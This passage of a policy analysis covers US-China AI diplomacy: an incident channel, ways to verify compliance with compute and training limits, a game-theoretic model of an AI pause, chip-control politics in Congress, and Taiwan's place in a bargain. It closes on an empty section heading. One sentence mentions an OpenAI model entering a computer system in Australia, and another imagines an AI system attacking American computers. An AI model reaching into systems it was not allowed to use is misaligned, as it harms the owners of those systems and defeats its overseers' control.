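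A channel for AI incidents could fail during a crisis, when it would matter most. The two countries' defence ministries already had a telephone link in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Routine exchanges would help more than better equipment, so the uncertainty about the November meeting is a bad sign.

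### Whom the record binds, and who has a say

The two governments have promised only to talk, to set up a communication channel and to leave nuclear decisions to humans. The agreements do not require any company to change a model or delay a release, and they do not impose duties on other countries or cut off their access to anything.

Other states have no vote in what the two governments agree, and so far they hardly need one. The incident channel is a partial exception, because incidents can affect other countries. The OpenAI model entered a computer system in Australia, and under a bilateral arrangement Australia would have no right to a warning.

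Nobody enforces these promises. If either government stopped answering, the other could only complain or stop answering too. The Geneva talks ended without a penalty for either government. The promises belong in the first row of the opening section's table, with hotlines and regular talks. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would move the two countries to the second row.

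## Could each side check that the other kept the deal?

The United States and China could already check a modest agreement on AI, but they would struggle to check strict limits on models or compute. The inspection methods that are ready now would reveal a lot about the inspected country, and most of the methods that would protect its secrets still need years of research. This has mattered little so far because the two governments have promised little more than to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but it would matter as soon as either had to restrict its own companies.

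### How inspection can make a country less safe

A deal between rivals holds only if each would notice cheating early enough to respond. Inspectors can provide that warning, but they also see things unrelated to the deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the other side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

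In their model, country A watches country B, which may secretly build weapons. A deal can work without any inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A's spies and satellites notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two countries save by having the deal, G is what B gains from succeeding instead of being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat. When weapons are slow to build and easy to see, λ is small and τ is large, so the two countries can do without inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, which raises the chance of detection but may help A in a war.

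The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have told which they were making. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few weapons it had.

Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. Saddam feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

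In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles and found a way to check compliance while limiting what inspections revealed. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time. They designed a sensor for one Soviet factory that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

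A large data centre, like a battleship, is easy to spot and takes a long time to build. The work inside is harder to check, as with aircraft production, because the same chips can serve a hospital one day and train a dangerous model the next. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of this mixing of uses. There is not yet a tool for checking AI comparable to the sensor at the missile factory.

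### What the methods can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides checking compliance into four parts. A country has to show that it trained and used its declared models as it claims, that those models meet the agreed requirements, that its known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

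| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | How many AI chips a country has, who owns them and roughly where they are | Trade data now, a full registry fairly soon | The size and location of a country's computing power |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and, with extra equipment, roughly what they are doing | Visits now, reliable monitoring equipment after more research | The layout of the site, and possibly code, models and customer data |
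| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is and, eventually, exactly what it has computed | Location checks fairly soon, the rest in roughly six to eight years | Little if the chip is secure, a great deal if it is not |
| Intelligence gathering | Large building projects, purchases and sometimes secret plans | Now | Whatever the spies find, including matters outside the deal |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough employees know about | As soon as both governments allow it | Whatever employees disclose, unless both sides limit the questions |

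### Counting chips and finding data centres

It would be easier for inspectors to track new AI chips than to find old ones, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, three companies make the necessary memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre.

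Existing chips are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. Their employer, the Existential Risk Observatory, promotes its own AI treaty, but they consider hidden chips the weakest point of any such treaty.

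Satellites can help find data centres. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs distinctive cooling equipment. In the one study behind the 10-megawatt figure, a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

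How much a hidden data center matters depends on the limit the deal sets on training. By MIRI's figures, a site with 10,000 H100 chips would pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in a little over a day. The same site would take about three years to pass 10²⁷ operations, the limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the site in time under the higher limit, but under the lower one they would have to find it before it opened.

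A chip count would also be politically awkward for China. If the estimates of smuggling are right, China would have to declare several hundred thousand chips that it was never supposed to have, so the two governments would probably need to agree on an amnesty first. American inspectors would also have to visit the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement at home.

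Software could confirm where chips are without a visit. A chip exchanges coded messages with servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The American government could try this first on exported chips, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export enforcement as a trial for later international agreements. China might be reluctant to adopt a system that the United States developed to enforce its chip controls.

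### Looking inside data centres

Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to check that no chips were moved, as soon as the two governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They are therefore fairly optimistic about a deal, even one needed very soon. But Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse such access, so this optimism is justified only if the governments are frightened enough to allow it.

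Inspectors on a visit can see that the chips are there, but not what they are computing. One way to check is to account for all the time the chips spend working. The operator declares every job, inspectors check a sample, and the time they cannot explain has to be too short for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or about 4% of that. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip-hours to rule out a single run.

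Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check the declared jobs. Inspectors could repeat parts of a job on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both countries guard. The inspecting country would make sure the machines gave accurate results, and the other country would control what information left the room. Devices outside the chips could also record the chips' power use or the data passing between them. These devices could be spying tools, so both countries would have to agree on a simple design, publish it and take some devices apart to check them.

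Power readings and similar measurements are imprecise, so they suit a high limit better than a low one. Ansari reports that software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in one set of experiments, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to deceive it. Precise monitoring might require millions of devices, one for each chip.

Some newer work would make this easier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of computers, without a processor that both countries have to trust. The paper does not address hidden computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors could check the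 cables without seeing any code, so this may be the closest equivalent to the missile sensor.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip could record the code and data it uses, and sign the record so that nobody could alter it later. Baker and colleagues think this could ultimately give the most precise results. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

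The United States and China would also each have to trust chips that the other had designed or made. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features on leading companies' chips, and manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later.

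A separate security processor next to each AI chip might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. When Ansari reviewed the subject in April 2026, nobody had built such a device and tested it against physical attack. Scher and Thiergart may have been right about the engineering, but they assumed that somebody would do the work.

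Some designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off. This would make enforcement much easier, but it would give that authority power over another country's economy. Ansari expects many governments to refuse this unless several countries have to agree before anyone can switch the chips off.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Each government will spy on the other with or without a deal, so intelligence is the one method that requires no permission. According to Coe and Vaynman, American and Soviet satellites made possible the first agreement limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972. A search of public sources alone, covering only the largest sites, found data centres that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. But satellite images cannot show what a chip is computing, and a government that accuses its rival of cheating may have to reveal an intelligence source to prove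 it.

People who work on AI know about activities that satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the data centres. A government that broke the rules on this scale would have to keep hundreds of people quiet. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, offer rewards for reports of violations and ask only questions from an agreed list.

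Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure. The doubts seem justified, because a government could give the work to a small group of loyal people, and AI is reducing the number of people needed. Human sources can reveal almost anything, but they can't be relied on to do so in time. Iraq kept most of its biological weapons programme hidden for years after the Gulf War, and inspectors learned of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

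### Gan's model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause in AI development. In the model, a leading country and a follower stop improving their AI while the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly starts again, it needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress, 81% at first, comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

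In a simplified version, the follower catches up ln(1 + u)/δ months after the leader stops. Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the ratio of its progress from that learning to its progress from its own research at the time the leader stops. The more the follower depends on the leader, the longer it takes to catch up.

The time a cheating follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, although the gap in ability stays the same. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computers and that their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more computers to use. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it started cheating one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it started after two years.

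Gan then asks when both countries would rather pause than race. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If the waiting country catches the cheating in time, it resumes development and both end up with 1.0. More monitoring makes timely detection more likely but costs more.

If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at a rate of m findings per month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when m is at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring at a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings per month. The deal therefore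 works only while the response time is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, and the response time falls below that at month 18.9.

At month 18, each country's payoff after paying for monitoring is still 1.044, slightly more than it would get from a race. At month 24 the payoff would be 0.699, so both countries would rather race, even though they could still deter cheating by spending enough on monitoring.

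| Change to the model | Last month in which the deal works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

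Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. Gan's pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, too little time would remain for a side that cheated to catch up before the pause ended, so that figure is not the date when the pause fails.

The inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Other reasonable choices change the results a lot. If Gan uses the project's much higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a deadly race, so its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months. The deal works only from then until month 10.4.

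In the model, a deal can also hold with a low chance of detection. The minimum level of monitoring gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough to make cheating a bad bet even though it would succeed about two times in three. At Gan's prices, the most monitoring that either country would pay for gives a 49% chance at the start of the pause, so a government that insisted on better than even odds would not sign.

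China may also be a stronger rival than the follower in the model, whose own research is equivalent to having less than 2% of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh of the computing power of the United States. If Chinese researchers used it as well as American researchers use theirs, Gan's results for stronger followers suggest that the deal would stop working between months 2.5 and 8.

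Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Gan assumes the cheating country can use its whole AI programme in secret, although chip counts and inspections should limit it to whatever it had hidden. Gan also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be the first to build AI that surpassed the best human experts in every field.

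Plan A includes a five-year pause, but the deal lasts less than three years in all of Gan's cases, so such a pause would need stronger terms than those in the model. The simplest would be to stop adding computers. The catch-up time would then stay at 12 months, because it shrinks only because computing power grows. Plan A instead adds huge numbers of chips, which makes a pause harder to protect the longer it lasts.

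### Which agreements need the least checking?

An agreement to warn each other about accidents needs almost no verification. If China failed to report an AI system that was attacking American computers, the Americans would probably discover the attack anyway, and they would be no worse off than without the agreement. Sharing testing methods also needs little verification, because each country can try the other's methods on its own models.

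Test results are harder to trust. The other country has to know that the model in the test is the one people use, and both sides may want to keep their models and test questions secret. Scher and Thiergart expect secure chips to help with this, although existing ones may not withstand a determined government. Chinese open-weight models are an exception, since American officials can download and test them without asking Beijing. China cannot do the same with the leading American models, so it would have more reason to ask for inspections.

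A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would be fairly easy to check, because publication is visible to everyone. It would be much harder to check how a government uses a model inside its own army or intelligence service. To confirm the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, for example, inspectors would have to see some of each country's most sensitive military systems. The two governments made that promise anyway, probably because neither wanted to let a machine make that decision.

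To verify limits on training, the two countries would need chip counts, inspections and some way to tell what the chips are doing. To verify a complete pause, they would also have to look for small experiments and new ideas, which leave little physical evidence. Interviews may be the only way to find those.

The United States and China could therefore start with a high limit on training and use intelligence and simple inspections while engineers developed better equipment. But the limit would have to come down as training methods improved. If the computation needed kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

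## Would politics in Washington and Beijing allow it?

Politics in the two capitals allows talks about AI and perhaps a modest exchange of safety methods. An agreement to limit either country's models would be much harder to reach, even if inspectors could verify compliance. China wants advanced chips and an end to American efforts to hold it back, while leading members of both parties in Congress want tighter limits on chip sales.

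### The American dispute

In May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* called for narrow talks on AI safety combined with "maximum pressure". Chris McGuire, who wrote it, led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations.

He accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind, so it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation complained about chip controls. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

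McGuire concludes that China will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. The United States could relax its chip controls and hope that a stronger China kept its promises, or wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. McGuire recommends a third option, tightening the controls until China fears American AI enough to want limits on it. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He also says that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, American models would be four times as capable as China's with an eight-month lead and 64 times as capable with a 24-month lead, although capability has no agreed unit.

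But a country with a two-year lead would have little reason to limit itself, and McGuire does not explain why Washington would agree to. He also does not offer to lift the controls if China cooperates, so the pressure would work only through fear. That fear might lead Beijing to spend more on its own chips instead of negotiating.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) replied from the Brookings Institution in July with *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They object to treating the talks as a negotiation. Under their proposal, technical officials would regularly share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, and neither country would make its safeguards conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control, so the two negotiated only the time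 and place of the announcement.

MacCarthy and Schonander would have the talks exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source companies. They reject letting China buy better chips in return for restricting its open models.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. McGuire also wants chip controls kept out of the talks, and he wrote that Trump should use the Beijing summit to prepare for a later agreement rather than to reach one. They differ mainly over whether talks are worth much before the balance of power changes. The Brookings plan is easier to carry out, but it does not address how to strike a bargain over limits.

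### Who has the leverage?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States can discuss AI safety because it is ahead. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* argues nearly the opposite. It says that a country that believes it is falling behind will see safety talks as a delaying tactic, whereas a narrow gap gives both countries a reason to agree on what neither may do.

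Both claims can be true, because they concern different kinds of agreement. When Washington is ahead, it gives up little by talking, but it also has less reason to accept limits. The nuclear record fits this distinction. The hotline and the test ban came in 1963, when the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the two were roughly equal. McGuire can fairly reply that the missile crisis, not a change in the balance, produced the agreements of 1963. But his plan aims at limits, and it would move the two countries further from the rough equality of 1972.

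### What Beijing would want

Chinese officials suspect that American safety proposals are meant to contain their country, and the chip controls reinforce the suspicion. Hu and Liu (2026), in *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, cite experts who say that Republicans and Democrats disagree about methods but both want to limit China's progress in AI. Their newspaper, the Global Times, is state-run and has reason to present American policy this way. Still, the suspicion has some basis, because McGuire openly recommends safety talks alongside a campaign to widen the American lead.

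Chips are also the most obvious thing China could demand in return for limits. According to McGuire, Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI. Offering older chips might not persuade Beijing, though. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers have ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry. Washington would probably have to offer newer chips or the machines to make them. Beijing could also ask for concessions outside AI, above all on Taiwan.

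China tends to fulfill its promises step by step, so it would probably carry out a small part of any deal, wait for a reward and then carry out a little more. This approach could suit two governments that distrust each other, but the American president would have to be able to grant and withdraw each reward. Xi has more freedom to do this than Trump, because China's legislature ratifies treaties but does not reject agreements that the party leadership has approved.

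### The pressures of autumn 2026

In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

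The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (the measure in American export rules), or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, runs the Treasury, so he also oversaw the writing of the chip rule. He could in principle coordinate the talks and the rule, but Chinese negotiators will find it hard to believe that safety and chips are separate subjects.

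Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also creates distrust. McGuire describes "distillation attacks" as part of a Chinese campaign to steal American AI technology. Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models despite rules against it.

Distillation makes even modest cooperation harder, because an American company that let Chinese testers question its best model at length would also be giving them training data. China would also give up more than the United States by promising to stop distillation, because it is behind and has more to learn from American models than the United States has to learn from Chinese ones.

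Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026) reports that Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November. He had acknowledged a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials believed to be a spy. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026).

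On 1 December Huang answered questions from two congressional committees. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican leadership, says he could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a former customer. He did not deny that chip smuggling had occurred, although in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it.

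Bessent says the affair did not come up between Trump and Xi, but it has had a clearer effect on Congress. In *젠슨 황 전화 한 통에 뒤집혔던 對中 칩 규제안…美 여야, 트럼프 압박*, a report in South Korea's *Financial News*, 박 (2026) describes lawmakers of both parties using the affair to push for tighter chip controls and to restrain Trump's conciliatory policy before he meets Xi again. According to the headline, a single phone call from Huang had once overturned a proposed restriction.

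### Congress closes in

Lawmakers wanted to tighten the controls well before the scandal. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. In September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the issue as he prepared to receive Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

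On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported such measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the most important of the three bills would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200.

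The measures were not yet law on 6 December. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and in January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of one. The administration would rather keep control of the decision. Asked about the chip controls, Bessent said "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*).

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are unlikely to be more flexible. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, has promised to block sales of high-end chips to China, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Invoking “national security,” Hakeem Jeffries pledges Democrats will block sales* (2026), which attacks him for the promise. Kight, Solender and Santaliz (2026) report in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* that leading Democrats also plan to investigate Huang's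 return.

Congress might still accept joint limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that a politician can want tighter chip controls and still support cooperation on safety. Leaving the existing controls in place, rather than relaxing them, would probably make Congress more likely to support a deal and Beijing less likely to accept it.

### Treaty or executive agreement

American law allows several kinds of promises to other countries, and the easiest to make are also the easiest to undo.

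| Form | Who must approve it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | New START, approved 71–26 in 2010 | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | The 1972 interim agreement on missiles | Needs support from both parties |
| Executive agreement | The president | The 1963 hotline | Cannot override an act of Congress, and the next president can end it |
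| Political commitment | The president | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Not legally binding |

The president alone can approve the incident channel and an exchange of testing methods. Limits on models could require more, because a 1961 law bars the government from committing the country to a militarily significant limit on its armaments except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. No court has decided whether a general-purpose AI model is an armament, but senators who opposed a deal would argue that it is.

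A later US president could withdraw even from a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew from the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Chinese leaders therefore have reason to want the benefits of a deal early, in case a later president cancels it.

### Promises on behalf of companies

Congress would usually also have to pass a separate law for a treaty to bind private companies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass the act that set criminal penalties and rules for inspecting private chemical plants. That eighteen-month delay is longer than most estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI. The president can act faster with export controls, as he did when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026,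 but no federal law clearly lets him cap the training that a company does in the United States.

Companies can also make decisions that look like foreign policy. Anthropic kept Chinese institutions out of its programme that uses Mythos to help outside organisations repair their software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. American officials might want to offer China similar help as part of a bargain, but they would need the company's cooperation as well as political cover.

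American companies also disagree about what the government should offer China. Nvidia's Huang argues that chip restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The controls reduce Nvidia's sales but also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. At least one powerful American company would therefore probably lobby against whatever the government offered China.

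### Can chip controls and joint limits coexist?

Chip controls have not stopped the talks so far. The two governments agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue and confirmed it in September, and neither has announced an end to it since the new chip rule took effect in November. Chip controls and a joint limit could even use some of the same tools. The November rule treats linked data centres as one and takes a customer's parent company into account, and inspectors enforcing a joint limit would have to do both.

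Limits on training are harder to combine with chip controls, because each country has to consider what happens if the deal collapses. If the controls stayed in place, the United States would resume the race with far more computing power. Americans could see that as insurance against Chinese cheating. Gan's model of a pause supports this view, because no deal works in the model when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. But the same advantage gives Beijing a reason to refuse, because China would slow down under the deal and still expect to lose if the Americans withdrew.

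The United States would therefore probably have to offer China chips in exchange for agreeing to limits, but it could restrict the sales. It could license newer chips for Chinese data centres that inspectors may visit, and stop deliveries if China broke the limits. Plan A's licensed data centres work in a similar way. China would receive computing power in stages, which suits its step-by-step approach, and the United States would know where the chips were.

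MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that raising such a trade now would damage the technical talks. If the defence bill passes this month, it would also prevent an American president from offering Blackwell-class chips to China before mid-2028 without going back to Congress. By then the next presidential election campaign will be under way.

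## Would Taiwan and US allies in Asia be traded away?

If Congress stops the president from offering China better chips, Beijing could ask for a concession on Taiwan instead. Neither government has publicly linked Taiwan to AI, and their AI agreements so far are too modest to require such a concession. But President Trump is holding back weapons for Taiwan while he negotiates with Xi Jinping, and governments in the region remember several times when Washington changed its China policy without consulting them.

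### Abandonment and entrapment

A country with an ally risks abandonment, when the ally breaks its promise to help, and entrapment, when the ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) argued that reducing one risk tends to increase the other. For example, if Japan commits itself more closely to the United States, Washington has more reason to defend it, but Japan is also more likely to end up in a war over Taiwan.

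The stronger partner has a similar problem. Snyder observed that a vague commitment gives a country more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one gives it more leverage over its adversary. American law requires Washington to help Taiwan defend itself, but the United States does not say whether it would fight. This ambiguity discourages Taiwan from declaring independence but also leaves the Taiwanese unsure of American help. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, but Taiwan has had none since 1980.

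Snyder also thought that two superpowers could make concessions to each other more easily than the great powers could before 1914, because they depended less on their allies. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, knew that Britain's growing ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he feared that loosening those ties would lose Britain both partners. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to worry about losing allies in this way. If the same is true of the United States and China, a deal on AI will be easier to reach, and US allies will have less influence over it. Taiwan is a partial exception, since the United States depends on it for chips.

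### The Nixon shock

On 15 July 1971 President Nixon announced on television that he would visit Beijing and that Henry Kissinger had already been there in secret. For two decades Japan had supported the American policy of containing China. Asakai, a former Japanese ambassador, had a recurring dream that Washington would reverse the policy without telling Tokyo, and Japanese diplomats called it "Asakai's nightmare".

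Schaller's *The Nixon 'Shocks' and U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations* recounts how little warning Japan had before Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit China. In October 1970 Nixon had promised to keep Prime Minister Eisaku Sato "fully informed" about China, and a week before the announcement the US defence secretary told Sato to expect no basic change. Schaller writes that Sato was leaving a cabinet meeting that had just reaffirmed Japan's support for Taiwan when he heard the news, three minutes before Nixon spoke.

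Sato instead told Australia's prime minister in a letter that he had known a few hours in advance. The letter is reproduced in a *cablegram to Canberra* from the Australian foreign ministry's archives. Schaller's version is more likely, because an American official reached Japan's ambassador in Washington only minutes before the broadcast, and Sato had reason to save face.

Three days later the ambassador, Nobuhiko Ushiba, told the same official what damage was likely. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Ushiba accepted the need for secrecy but expected Sato's opponents to argue that Japan could no longer believe American promises on other subjects either, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from Okinawa.

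Nixon later said that he and Kissinger had also threatened to let Japan build nuclear weapons if China obstructed the US-Japan alliance. Schaller found some support for this in the US defence secretary's hints in Tokyo that July, though Kissinger called those remarks unauthorised. If Nixon was telling the truth, he was bargaining over Japan's future in talks with China that Japan did not know about.

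The alliance survived, and the United States returned Okinawa in May 1972. But Japan stopped waiting for Washington and established diplomatic relations with Beijing that September, more than six years before the United States did.

### Derecognition and the Six Assurances

In the Shanghai Communiqué, issued during Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, and it did not challenge that view. It also stated its ultimate objective of withdrawing its forces from Taiwan. The two governments said they opposed major countries colluding against others, although Taiwan had no part in writing the communiqué.

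On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan's president had learned of the decision only hours before the announcement. Some members of Congress called this a betrayal. In April Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to making available the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself.

China then pressed for an end to the arms sales. In August 1982, the United States said in a third communiqué that it did not seek to sell arms to Taiwan over the long term and intended to reduce its sales gradually. Five weeks earlier, President Reagan had sent Taiwan's president a private message, later known as the Six Assurances, about the negotiations.

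According to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026), Reagan assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them, to mediate, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on who should rule Taiwan. The sixth assurance was that the United States would never press Taiwan to negotiate with China.

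The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, has published the cables, which contain more than the six promises. Washington also told Taiwan that any understanding on arms sales would no longer hold if Chinese policy became more hostile. It offered intelligence briefings on Chinese forces and announced three immediate steps, including the transfer of fighter aircraft. These assurances served Taiwan fairly well, since the United States still sells it weapons 44 years later.

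Five of the Six Assurances that Reagan gave Taiwan describe only what the United States had not agreed to by July 1982, so a later president could claim to be free to agree to it. The US government kept the original text secret until 2020 and told Taiwan not to mention Reagan when publishing a version of it.

### Taiwan's chips in a bargain

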